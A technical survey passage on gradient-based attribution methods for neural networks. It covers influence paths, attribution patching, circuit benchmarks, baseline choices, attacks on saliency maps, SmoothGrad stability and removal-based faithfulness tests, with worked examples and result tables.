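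A network that reads a sentence word by word uses the same units at every word, so an explanation has to identify both which units matter and when. An LSTM is one such network. It carries a memory from word to word, with gates that control what enters, stays in and leaves the memory. *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (Lu, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem by dividing influence among routes through the network. Three of the five inventors of Internal Influence co-wrote the paper.

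They studied how the model chooses between "run" and "runs" after a subject such as "boys". Their quantity of interest is the score of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one. To isolate grammatical number, they used the midpoint between the vectors for the singular and plural forms of the noun as a number-neutral baseline. The distribution of interest is the straight line from the neutral sentence to the actual one. Multiplying the influence by the difference between the two sentences gives an attribution, as in Integrated Gradients.

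The chain rule then splits the influence of an input s on an output t into one term for each path p between them:

$$\text{influence of } s \text{ on } t=\sum_{p}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\big[d_1(x)\,d_2(x)\cdots d_m(x)\big]$$

where d₁, …, dₘ are the slopes of the successive steps along p. In the earlier network with two hidden units, for example, the influence of x₁ at (2, 1) consists of 3 through z₁ and 2 through z₂.

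In the LSTM, most of the influence of the subject's grammatical number followed a single path through two units that earlier researchers had found by disabling parts of the network. When a noun of the opposite number came between subject and verb, such as "tree" after "boys", it added an opposing contribution along an equivalent path without weakening the subject's contribution. The model chose the wrong verb form when the opposing contribution was larger.

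Lu and colleagues conclude that the model has general knowledge of number agreement rather than a collection of statistical shortcuts. The single path is good evidence that the model handles number consistently across sentences. It is weaker evidence for a grammatical rule, because a rule would apply only to the subject, and other nouns here affect the verb through the same kind of path.

*Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* extends the method to a transformer. A transformer has too many paths to examine one by one, so the paper groups paths that pass through the same chosen nodes into patterns. It found that a significant part of the influence flowed through skip connections rather than attention heads.

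### Attribution patching

The filter experiments did not multiply influence by the change in activation. That product later became a standard tool for studying language models, called attribution patching. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda proposed it as a fast approximation to activation patching, an experiment that replaces part of a model's internal state.

Activation patching uses two contrasting prompts. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" should continue with "Mary", and swapping the names makes "John" the right answer. Researchers run the model on one prompt but replace the activation of one component, such as an attention head, with its value from the other prompt. They then record the change in a score M, such as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". If a is the original activation and δ the difference between the two activations,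 the exact effect and the attribution patching estimate are

$$\Delta=M(a+\delta)-M(a),\qquad \hat\Delta=\nabla M(a)\cdot\delta$$

Multiplying a component's influence at a single input by the change in its activation gives an estimate of the effect. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together, whereas measuring the exact effect requires a separate run for each component.

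The earlier network, g = 3 ReLU(z₁ + z₂ − 2) − z₂, shows how the estimate can fail. At (2, 1) the output is 2 and its slope with respect to z₁ is 3. Replacing z₁ by 0 lowers the output to −1, an exact effect of −3, but the estimate is 3 × (−2) = −6. The estimate is too large because it assumes the slope stays at 3, while the ReLU switches off halfway through the change. The slope at z₁ = 0 is zero, so using it instead would give an estimate of 0. Averaging the slope over the whole change gives 1.5 × (−2) = −3, the exact effect.

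*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) describes two integrated variants based on this idea. One moves the input from one prompt to the other in several steps and averages the gradients at the hidden components. It is close to conductance, but it multiplies the average gradient by the average change in activation, while conductance multiplies the two at each step and then averages the products. The other variant moves the activations along a straight line, one layer at a time. With five steps, the input variant needs about five times as many passes as attribution patching, and the activation variant needs five times as many for every layer.

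### How well the estimates predict real replacements

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, compared attribution patching with activation patching in eight language models, using 100 pairs of prompts like the one about Mary and John. They also tested their own method, relevance patching, which keeps the change in activation but replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. The table gives correlations with the exact effects for five of the models, with attribution patching first and relevance patching second. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer adds its output, and MLPs are the blocks of ordinary hidden units between attention layers.

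| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75 / 0.97 | 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.20 / 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74 / 0.85 | 0.46 / 0.97 | 0.01 / 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 / 0.87 | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 / 0.77 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.91 / 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 / 0.55 | 0.40 / 0.57 | 0.47 / 0.62 |

In most of these models, the gradient estimates the effects of attention outputs well, but its estimates for MLP outputs are often poor. In GPT-2 large, their correlation with the exact effects of the MLPs is almost zero. Relevance patching does better in nearly every case, although neither method does well in Qwen2-7B. Correlation ignores scale, so a method whose estimates were exactly double the true effects would still score 1.

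Layer-wise relevance propagation predicts these interventions better than the gradient does, even though only the gradient satisfies implementation invariance. That axiom ensures that equal functions get equal scores, but not that the gradient is accurate over a large change. The method's rule for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, suggests why it predicts better. GELU computes x·Φ(x), where Φ(x) lies between 0 and 1. The rule treats Φ(x) as a constant, so it multiplies the backward signal by the output divided by the input. That ratio equals the average slope between zero and x, which can be a better guide to a large change than the slope at x.

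Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error of attribution patching on the five components with the largest exact effects. The average error, divided by the range of the exact effects, ran from 7% to 69% across fourteen combinations of model and task. They traced most of the error to the non-linear response of the layers above the component. The curvature of the component's own activation function had almost no correlation with the curvature that produces the error, and correcting for the activation function's curvature made the estimates worse.

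Their own correction adds the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, ½δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the activation. One extra backward pass computes this term without forming the whole matrix. For large changes, they split δ into several steps and correct each one. The table shows the percentage error for six of the combinations. "Names" stands for the task about Mary and John, and "facts" for completing factual statements.

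| Model and task | Attribution patching | Correction, 1 step | Correction, 5 steps | Integrated Gradients, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too slow |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | too slow |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |

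Integrated Gradients here averages the slope for each attention head separately, along the line between that head's two activations. Zhang and Wang estimate that running it on the larger models would take about 25 days on one GPU for a single task.

The correction works well for names in GPT-2 and Llama but barely helps with facts. This is puzzling because both the correction and Integrated Gradients should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows. For names in Pythia-410M, the error of Integrated Gradients was no lower with 35 steps than with ten, so curvature alone probably doesn't explain the remaining error. One possible cause is that the formulas describe a different change from the one the reference experiment makes.

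Errors of this size can change which components a researcher studies. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by its exact effect but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated the effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved it up to 12th. Attribution patching still found 19 of the 20 most important heads for this task, so it is useful for listing candidates.

### Errors that averaging does not remove

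Internal Influence averages over inputs. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that averaging over many prompts often doesn't cancel the errors of attribution patching, because a component's error tends to recur with the same sign from prompt to prompt. In an example with GPT-2, four components accounted for 80% of the total error.

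Recurring errors are predictable, so Zhang and colleagues tried to correct them. They measured the effects of some components exactly on a few prompts and added each component's average error to its estimates for other prompts. For factual statements, this reduced the error of the average effects by 75% to 79% in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. But for the task about names, it increased the error by 52% in one of the models. The researchers had measured mainly components with large estimates, which were not representative.

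They also correct estimates within a single prompt, where the errors for many components have the same sign. They measure a small sample of components exactly, take the median error and add it to every estimate they have not checked. They use the remaining computing time to measure the components with the largest estimates exactly. With 256 measurements per layer of Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17% to 26% lower than when they used the same computing time only to check the largest estimates. The reduction was 14% to 18% in a model with 32 billion parameters.

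### From single components to circuits

Researchers usually want to find a circuit, a small part of the model that can perform a task on its own. Good estimates for single components don't guarantee a good circuit, because components interact. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tests circuits directly.

For each method, Mueller and colleagues score the connections between components, keep the highest-scoring ones and replace everything that passes through the others with values from the contrasting prompt. A circuit's faithfulness is then

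$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where m is a difference between the logits of two answers, C is the circuit, N the full model and ∅ the model with every connection replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the full model's logit difference. Mueller and colleagues compute it for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and measure the area between the resulting curve and 1. A lower score is better, and 0 is perfect.

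| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Names, Gemma-2 | Names, Llama-3.1 | Hard science questions, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Activation patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Input variant | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Activation variant | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 |
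| Attribution patching, whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.69 |

Mueller and colleagues rank the input variant first overall, but its lead is small. Its average score over all eleven combinations of model and task is 0.068, against 0.075 for plain attribution patching and 0.095 for the activation variant. Integration helps greatly with names in Qwen-2.5 but hurts results on the hard science questions. The method in the bottom row scores whole components instead of connections. It does badly because keeping a component means keeping all its outgoing connections, which quickly makes the circuit large.

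In Qwen-2.5, exact activation patching produced much worse circuits than its approximation. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because the exact method is slow, so they could only run it on fewer examples. They also point out that exact patching measures the effect of removing one connection at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together. So we can't use the benchmark to judge how accurate the individual scores are.

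The gradient in these methods is also easy to replace. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* replaces it with relevance propagation in both attribution patching and the input variant, and tests the results on the same benchmark.

### Scores for sparse autoencoder features

A single hidden unit often responds to several unrelated things, which makes a circuit of units hard to interpret. Researchers therefore also score the features of sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a layer's values as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. As with units, a feature's score is its change between the two prompts times the slope of the output with respect to that feature, with or without integration.

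The features don't reproduce the layer's values exactly, so the calculation needs an error term for the remainder. Without it, the features would not form a slice, because information could reach the output without passing through them. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues show that removing the residual stream's error terms from Pythia-70M, a small language model, severely damages its performance on subject–verb agreement, so the features miss something that the model uses.

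With the error terms included, about 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance on this task, while it took about 1,500 ordinary units to account for half of it. This agrees with earlier results by Samuel Marks and colleagues, who had scored the features with Integrated Gradients. Relevance patching found similarly faithful circuits with one backward pass, compared with ten steps for Integrated Gradients.

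A shorter list of features is easier to read, but the features may not match the concepts a researcher has in mind. In another part of their benchmark, Mueller and colleagues looked for the part of a layer that stores a given concept, such as the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. They replaced that part with its value from another prompt and checked whether the model's answer changed as predicted. On easy science questions, the prediction held in 69% of cases for ordinary units in Llama-3.1 and in 55% for sparse autoencoder features, averaged over layers. In Gemma-2 the figures were 63% and 54%. A trained mask selected the units and features, so gradient scores did not cause the lower figures.

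## Choosing the inputs to average over: baselines, noise and real data

An averaged gradient depends on the choice of inputs, and many common choices are artificial. An image network rarely receives photographs that are nearly black or covered in random speckle, so its gradients on them may be a poor guide to how it processes ordinary photographs. Leino and colleagues claim that their measure satisfies distributional faithfulness, the requirement that an explanation be based on the network's behaviour on inputs it actually receives.

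### How far each method strays from real inputs

A Saliency Map uses one real photograph, and an influence averaged over all the cat pictures in a dataset uses only real ones, so both seem to pass this test. But the axioms don't guarantee that a method will pass. Distributional marginality makes influence ignore everything outside the distribution of interest, but that distribution can be anything, including pure noise, so the user has to choose one made up of real inputs.

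Integrated Gradients with a black baseline averages gradients over darkened copies of the photograph. Mildly darkened copies are harmless, but the attributions depend mostly on severely darkened ones. In the brightening experiment from the background section, the scores for most pictures levelled off at about a fifth of full brightness. Attributions add up to the change in the score, so for those pictures nearly all of the total comes from copies darker than that.

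SmoothGrad centres its noise on the photograph but gives almost no weight to the photograph itself or to anything close to it, because small changes to 150,528 numbers add up. If the brightness range is 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.15, a typical copy lies 0.15 × √150,528 ≈ 58 from the photograph, and about 95% of copies lie between 58.0 and 58.4 from it. For comparison, changing every value by half the range would give a distance of 194.

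### The black baseline and its alternatives

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, studied how the baseline affects Integrated Gradients maps of Inception V4. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale received no credit because the factor (x_i − x′_i) is zero there. A baseline of any other single colour likewise gives no credit to pixels of that colour.

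The problem isn't limited to pictures. Suppose a medical model has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient's reading is 0. With a baseline of zero, blood sugar gets an attribution of zero, even though that reading would be fatal. The baseline was supposed to represent missing information, but this model treats zero as a dangerously low measurement.

Sturmfels and colleagues compared four alternatives for images:

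| Baseline | How to make it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Farthest image | Move each value to the end of its range that is farther away | Contains a lot of information about the photograph |
| Blurred image | Blur the photograph | Favours edges and fine texture, because pixels that resemble their neighbours barely change |
| Uniform noise | Draw each value at random from the whole range | Values that happen to land near the photograph's get almost no credit |
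| Gaussian noise | Add random noise to the photograph | Same as for uniform noise |

Averaging over many baselines removes the accidental gaps for the two kinds of noise. It also changes what "missing" means, because we now assume that an unknown pixel could have any of a range of values, with stated probabilities, rather than that it is black.

### Baselines drawn from real data

The training data provide a natural choice for those probabilities. Erion and colleagues proposed this version under the name expected gradients, which Sturmfels and colleagues write as

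$$\text{EG}_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D,\;\alpha\sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\right]$$

This is Gradient SHAP without the added noise. Each baseline x′ comes from the data D, and α is a random number between 0 and 1.

A single black pixel shows the benefit of drawing baselines from the data. Let the score be f = 1 − x, where x is the pixel's brightness, so darker pixels score higher. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives a black pixel (x = 0) no credit. If the average brightness in the data is 0.4, expected gradients gives it (0 − 0.4) × (−1) = 0.4, which is the difference between its score of 1 and the average score of 0.6.

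Expected gradients converges more slowly than Integrated Gradients because it has to sample baselines as well as points along the path. Using real images as baselines also doesn't make the method distributionally faithful. The point halfway between a goldfinch and a killer whale is a blend of the two images, and Sturmfels and colleagues acknowledge that such blends generally lie outside the training distribution.

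Sturmfels and colleagues also removed the top-ranked pixels from 1,000 pictures and measured how far the score fell. Baselines from training data and from uniform noise did better than most others. The blurred baseline did as well as these when the test replaced the removed pixels with blurred ones, which suggests that such tests favour baselines that resemble the replacement. They do not name a best baseline.

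Expected gradients with a Gaussian baseline can give very different results from SmoothGrad multiplied by the input, although the formulas look alike and the article calls the two methods quite similar. For the linear function 3x, SmoothGrad times input gives 3x, while expected gradients gives zero because the baselines scatter evenly around x. The article's formula for the Gaussian baseline also has the wrong sign, since x − x′ is minus the noise.

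Data baselines also complicate summarising a whole dataset with Integrated Gradients. Swapping the input and the baseline reverses the sign of every attribution. If both come from the same data, each pair is as likely in one order as in the other, so the average attribution of every feature is exactly zero. Influence doesn't have this problem. For the function 3x, for example, it is 3 over any dataset.

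Lelièvre and Chen (2024), in *Integrated Gradient Correlation*, avoid the cancellation by weighting. They multiply each attribution by the amount by which the true answer y exceeds its average, and then average over the data:

$$h_j=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[A_j(x)\,(y-\mu_y)\big]}{\sigma_{f}\,\sigma_y}$$

Here A_j(x) is the attribution of input j with data baselines, μ_y is the average of the true answers y, and σ_f and σ_y are the standard deviations of the predictions and the true answers. By completeness, these scores add up to the correlation between predictions and true answers.

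Lelièvre and Chen applied the method to a network that estimates a picture's contrast from a brain scan of the person viewing it. They prefer data baselines here because a resting brain is rarely at zero activity. The network's estimates correlated at 0.56 with the true contrast. The first visual area, V1, contributed positively, and the next areas contributed negatively, perhaps to correct overestimates. Like Leino and colleagues, Lelièvre and Chen consider such summaries unsuitable for the pixels of ordinary photographs.

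### Shifting every input by a constant

A programmer can store black as 0 and white as 1, or black as −1 and white as 0. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, used this freedom to test explanations. If a first-layer unit computes w·x + b and we add a constant m to every input, changing b to b − w·m cancels the shift:

$$w\cdot(x+m)+(b-w\cdot m)=w\cdot x+b$$

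The two networks have the same weights and give the same answer for every picture, so Kindermans and colleagues argue that their explanations should match too. They tested this on a network that recognises handwritten digits. The pattern they found also appears in the function 3x at a pixel value of 0.2. After a shift of −1, the pixel value is −0.8 and the function is 3x + 3, so the output is still 0.6.

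| Method | Black = 0, white = 1 | Black = −1, white = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 3 |
| Gradient times input | 0.6 | −2.4 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline of zero | 0.6 | −2.4 |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.6 | 0.6 |

SmoothGrad behaves like whichever method it smooths, so it passes with the plain gradient and fails with gradient times input.

Integrated Gradients fails here because of how the user specified the baseline. After the shift, zero means white, and −2.4 is the correct difference between the output and its value for a white pixel. Kindermans and colleagues also shifted the inputs by a picture of a checkered box, and then even the black baseline failed, because they defined "black" as the lowest pixel value everywhere. In the shifted encoding, the original black image becomes the checkered box, so using the box as the baseline would restore the original attributions.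 Shifting the baseline along with the inputs works for every shift, because x − x′ and the slopes along the line stay the same. Baselines drawn from the data pass the test automatically, since they shift with the inputs.

The test is still a useful warning, because many programs subtract the average colour from a picture before passing it to the network. A user who then leaves the baseline at zero is comparing the picture with a uniform image of that colour, and may not know it.

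Gradient times input has no baseline to adjust, so anyone who controls the encoding can control the map. Shifting pixel i by s_i divided by its slope, minus x_i, gives it a score of s_i, provided the slope is non-zero. Kindermans and colleagues set out to build such a shift from a hand-drawn cat.

### Paths that adapt to the network

Another option is to keep the baseline and change the path. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, trace some of the speckle in Integrated Gradients maps to the straight line. They found that the gradient along that line is about ten times larger than the rate at which the score changes, so most of the gradient points in other directions. The resulting contributions from irrelevant pixels cancel in the total, but not always for each pixel.

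Their method starts at the baseline, finds the 10% of unfinished pixels with the smallest slopes, and moves only those towards their final values. It repeats this until it reaches the photograph. Pixels with large slopes move last, in the hope that their slopes will have shrunk by then.

A guided path, which moves each feature when it matters least, can take away credit the feature deserves. Let f = x₁ + x₁x₂, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1). Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 to x₁ and 0.5 to x₂. At the baseline, the slope is 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, so the guided path moves x₂ first, which has no effect on the output. It then moves x₁, whose slope is now 2. The attributions are therefore 2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, even though setting x₂ back to 0 would halve the output.

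The example also shows that the guided method breaks linearity. For x₁ alone it gives (1, 0), and for x₁x₂ alone it gives (0.5, 0.5), because equal slopes make both features move together. These add up to (1.5, 0.5), but the method gives (2, 0) for x₁ + x₁x₂. Kapishnikov and colleagues leave additivity to further study.

The guided path also produces pictures in which some pixels have reached their final values and others are still black, which are even less natural than a darkened photograph. Forcing the path to return to the straight line at fixed points, called anchors, can limit this. The following table shows how well the maps match regions marked by people, where a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

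| Method | ImageNet, black baseline | ImageNet, two random baselines | Retina scans, black baseline | Retina scans, two random baselines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.655 | 0.689 | 0.833 | 0.791 |
| Guided, no anchors | 0.712 | 0.722 | 0.619 | 0.510 |
| Guided, 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.704 | 0.863 | 0.792 |

Without anchors, the guided method did worse on the retina scans than an edge detector, which scored 0.643. With 20 anchors, it did at least as well as Integrated Gradients in every column. But agreement with human markings measures plausibility, so we can't use these scores to judge whether the cleaner maps are more faithful to the network.

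### When two inputs are always equal

Even averaging over real inputs may not guarantee distributional faithfulness. Suppose two features, x₁ and x₂, are equal throughout the dataset. The functions f = x₁ and f = x₂ then give the same output for every real input, yet their influences are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

Distributional marginality doesn't prevent this, because it compares slopes at real inputs, and a slope describes a step away from them. The slope for x₁ is the effect of raising x₁ while x₂ stays fixed, which never happens in the data. More generally, take

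$$f_c=x_1+c\,(x_1-x_2)$$

For every c, this function equals x₁ on all the data, but its influences are 1 + c and −c. With c = 100, they are 101 and −100. Taking baselines from real data doesn't change these influences, because the slopes are the same everywhere.

A measure that depended only on outputs for real inputs could not satisfy linear agreement. It would have to give x₁ the same influence in f = x₁ and f = x₂, but linear agreement requires an influence of 1 in the first and 0 in the second.

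One solution is to keep only the part of the gradient that points along directions in which the data vary. Here the only such direction is (1, 1), and the result is (0.5, 0.5) for every f_c. This correction violates both distributional marginality and linear agreement. The functions x₁ and x₁ + x₂ have the same slope for x₁ everywhere, but the corrected influence of x₁ is 0.5 in the first and 1 in the second. The correction also requires knowing the directions in which the data vary, which nobody knows exactly for photographs.

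Sturmfels and colleagues describe the choice as whether an attribution method should be "true to the model" or "true to the data". If x₁ and x₂ are two thermometers and one of them may break, an engineer needs to know whether their influences are (1, 0) or (0, 1). If the two inputs can only change together, only the sum of their influences matters, and that sum is 1 for every f_c.

In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) tested duplication on movement data by copying one sensor reading into an extra input. Integrated Gradients attributed 0.42 to the original and 0.40 to the copy. They count this as a failure because they want the explanation to stay the same when someone merges the two inputs. But a network that computes 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ uses both inputs, so splitting the credit describes it correctly.

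### Changing the map but not the prediction

Anyone who can edit a network can exploit this gap by adding a term such as c(x₁ − x₂), which alters the map and leaves every prediction on real data unchanged. (Adding the same function to all the logits also changes their gradients without changing any probability.)

An attacker who can't edit the network can still manipulate the attribution map by changing the input. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* defines an attribution attack as a small change to the input that keeps the predicted class but changes the map as much as possible. In one version, the top-k attack, the attacker tries to shift attribution away from the k highest-scoring pixels. In another, the attacker tries to produce a specific map while keeping the network's outputs similar.

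A function with a tiny ripple shows why this is possible:

$$f(x)=x+w\sin(x/w),\qquad f'(x)=1+\cos(x/w)$$

With w = 0.001, f(x) stays within 0.001 of x, but its slope varies between 0 and 2. Moving x from 0 to 0.00314 changes the slope from 2 to 0 but barely changes the output.

In a ReLU network, the slopes are constant within each linear region, so an attacker can't tell which way to move the input to change them. Attackers usually get around this by replacing each ReLU with a smooth curve during the search. Attacking the plain gradient also takes much less computation than attacking Integrated Gradients or SmoothGrad. In a test with 200 ImageNet images, changes designed only against Saliency Maps also altered the Integrated Gradients maps, and altered the SmoothGrad maps less.

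### The width of the noise

SmoothGrad resists such attacks because it averages over the ripples. For the rippled function, its value is

$$1+e^{-\sigma^2/(2w^2)}\cos(x/w)$$

When the noise is as wide as the ripple (σ = w), the swing shrinks to 61% of its original size. At σ = 3w it shrinks to about 1%, and the averaged gradient is close to 1 everywhere. The same averaging removes narrow ripples added in directions in which the data never vary, but not a broad term such as c(x₁ − x₂).

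The formula treats a meaningless ripple the same way as a pattern that the network relies on. For f = sin x, noise with σ = 3 reduces every slope to at most 0.011, although the function ranges between −1 and 1. Widening the noise makes a map more stable by discarding detail, and the user has to decide how much of that detail matters.

*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* describes stability with a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast something can change. A map g has the constant λ if

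$$\|g(x)-g(x')\|\le\lambda\,\|x-x'\|$$

for all inputs x and x′, where the bars stand for length. A small λ means that nearby inputs must have similar maps.

The paper's first theorem, that the plain gradient is stable wherever the network isn't steep, is wrong as stated. The rippled function is never steeper than 2, but its slope changes at a rate of up to 1/w, which is 1,000 here and can be as large as we like. The proof divides by the distance between two inputs without ruling out that this distance is tiny. It does show that two gradients can't differ by more than twice the maximum steepness.

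The theorem about SmoothGrad is sound. SmoothGrad is the gradient of the blurred function, so its rate of change is given by the blurred function's second derivatives, which equal

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^4}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\varepsilon\varepsilon^{\top}-\sigma^2I)\,f(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

If the absolute value of the output never exceeds F, each of the two terms in the bracket contributes at most Fσ². Adding them and dividing by σ⁴ gives λ ≤ 2F/σ². Doubling the noise's standard deviation σ therefore cuts this bound to a quarter, regardless of the number of pixels.

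The limit is too loose to explain how SmoothGrad behaves under realistic attacks. For a probability, F is 1, and with σ = 0.2 the limit is λ ≤ 50. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 picture by 2 steps out of 255 moves it a distance of about 3, so the theorem limits the change in the map to about 150. But SmoothGrad's gradient of a probability is never longer than 0.4/σ = 2, so two maps can't differ by more than 4.

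The researchers attacked 500 very small photographs from CIFAR-10 and 1,000 pictures from ImageNet. The table shows the results of the top-k attack. In each cell, the first number is the difference in direction between the maps before and after the attack (lower is more stable), and the second is the correlation between their pixel rankings (higher is more stable). Each number is the area under a curve across four attack strengths, so the correlations can exceed 1.

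| Dataset and SmoothGrad noise | Saliency Map | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 0.70 / 1.85 | 0.60 / 1.96 | 0.62 / 1.67 |
| ImageNet, 20% | 0.93 / 1.73 | 0.76 / 1.90 | 0.49 / 2.08 |

On ImageNet, SmoothGrad is clearly the most stable and the Saliency Map the least. On CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients leads on both measures, and SmoothGrad has the lowest rank correlation. The ImageNet tests used wider noise, larger images and a different network, so we can't tell how much the noise contributed to the difference. In these tests the researchers multiplied the gradient and SmoothGrad by the input, so the scores aren't for the plain versions of those two methods.

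Training can also make a network's gradients more stable, but sometimes with a large loss of accuracy. One training method reduced the first number on CIFAR-10 to 0.12 for the Saliency Map and 0.06 for Integrated Gradients, the best results of the methods compared. That network's accuracy was 49.5%, against more than 81% for the networks trained with the two rival methods.

### What smoothing hides

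*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure how much faithfulness is lost through smoothing. It treats methods such as SmoothGrad as low-pass filters, which keep coarse patterns and remove fine ones. It measures complexity by expected frequency, which is high for a grainy map and low for a smooth one. It measures unfaithfulness by the explanation gap, the squared difference between the gradients of the original network and those of the smoothed function that the method actually explains. Because that function is usually unavailable, the paper estimates the gap from the change in expected frequency.

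The table gives expected frequency on the paper's scale, with the estimated gap in brackets.

| Network | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small ReLU network | 0.390 (0) | 0.286 (0.104) | 0.396 (0.007) |
| Same design, smooth activations | 0.202 (0) | 0.196 (0.005) | 0.205 (0.003) |
| ResNet-50 | 0.263 (0) | 0.247 (0.017) | 0.253 (0.010) |
| Vision transformer | 0.222 (0) | 0.221 (0.001) | 0.221 (0.001) |

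SmoothGrad removes about a quarter of the graininess in the small ReLU network but hardly changes the maps of the transformer. Replacing the ReLUs with smooth activation functions before training makes the plain gradient smoother than SmoothGrad's maps of the original network. This is a good option for someone about to train a network, but it doesn't help explain one already in use.

The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition, so the zeros in the table aren't evidence that it is faithful in any wider sense. Its gap would be zero even for a saturated score, where it fails to show that the input matters. Another weakness of the estimate is that expected frequency ignores position. Mehrpanah and colleagues list this as an advantage, but it means that a mirror image of the gradient map would have an estimated gap of zero while highlighting the wrong pixels. The small values for Integrated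 Gradients therefore show only that its maps are about as grainy as the gradient's.

### Stability without faithfulness

Sengupta and colleagues propose a score for stability alone, the Explanation Reliability Index:

$$\text{ERI}=\frac{1}{1+\Delta}$$

where Δ is the average distance between an explanation and its new version after a harmless change, such as slight noise, a duplicated input, further training or the next moment in a recording. An explanation that never changes scores 1. If the distance is the ordinary Euclidean one, the score also depends on scale: dividing all attributions by 100 would raise an index of 0.5 to 0.99 without changing any ranking.

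A method that returns the same list of numbers for every input gets a perfect score for stability over time, even though the list is useless. Sengupta and colleagues showed this by comparing such a list with gradient times input, using each to select inputs for a second model. That model accounted for 87% of the variance when gradient times input selected its inputs, and for none when the constant list did. Yet gradient times input scored 0.21 for stability, while the constant list scored 1.

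More surprisingly, their main results show that random scores changed less from one moment to the next than Integrated Gradients scores did on all three datasets (brain recordings, movement data and Norwegian electricity demand). For electricity demand, Δ was 0.006 for random scores and 0.95 for Integrated Gradients.

Sengupta and colleagues call reliability necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. "Necessary" is too strong for small changes to the input, because a network can change its behaviour abruptly. The function max(x₁, x₂) equals x₁ at (1.01, 1) and x₂ at (1, 1.01). Its gradient jumps from (1, 0) to (0, 1) between these points, so a faithful account of its local behaviour has to jump too. SmoothGrad with wide noise gives nearly (0.5, 0.5) at both, which is more stable but hides the function's switch from one input to the other.

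## Faithfulness tested by removing inputs

Unlike a stability test, a removal test checks an explanation against the network's behaviour. The tester deletes inputs in order of their scores, usually by setting pixels to black or to an average colour, and records the output after each step. If the scores correctly describe what the network relies on, deleting the highest-scoring inputs first should make the output fall quickly. The experiments on hidden units described earlier used the same idea inside the network, but most removal tests delete pixels.

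### Necessary inputs and sufficient inputs

An input is necessary if the output falls sharply without it, and sufficient if it can produce the output alone. Suppose two inputs are both 1, and removing an input means setting it to 0. For min(x₁, x₂), each input is necessary, because removing either one reduces the output from 1 to 0, but neither is sufficient. For max(x₁, x₂), each input is sufficient and neither is necessary.

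*Interpreting Interpretations* (Wang, Mardziel and colleagues, 2020) uses max(x₁, x₂) to show that a removal test can overlook a bad explanation. It adds a third input, x₃, which has no effect on the output, and sets all three inputs to 1. The table compares three sets of scores. The highest-scoring input always goes first, whether we remove inputs from the full set or add them to an empty one.

| Scores of x₁, x₂ and x₃ | Output after removing 0, 1, 2 and 3 inputs | Output after adding 0, 1, 2 and 3 inputs |
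|---|---|---|
| 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| 2/3, 0, 1/3 | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |

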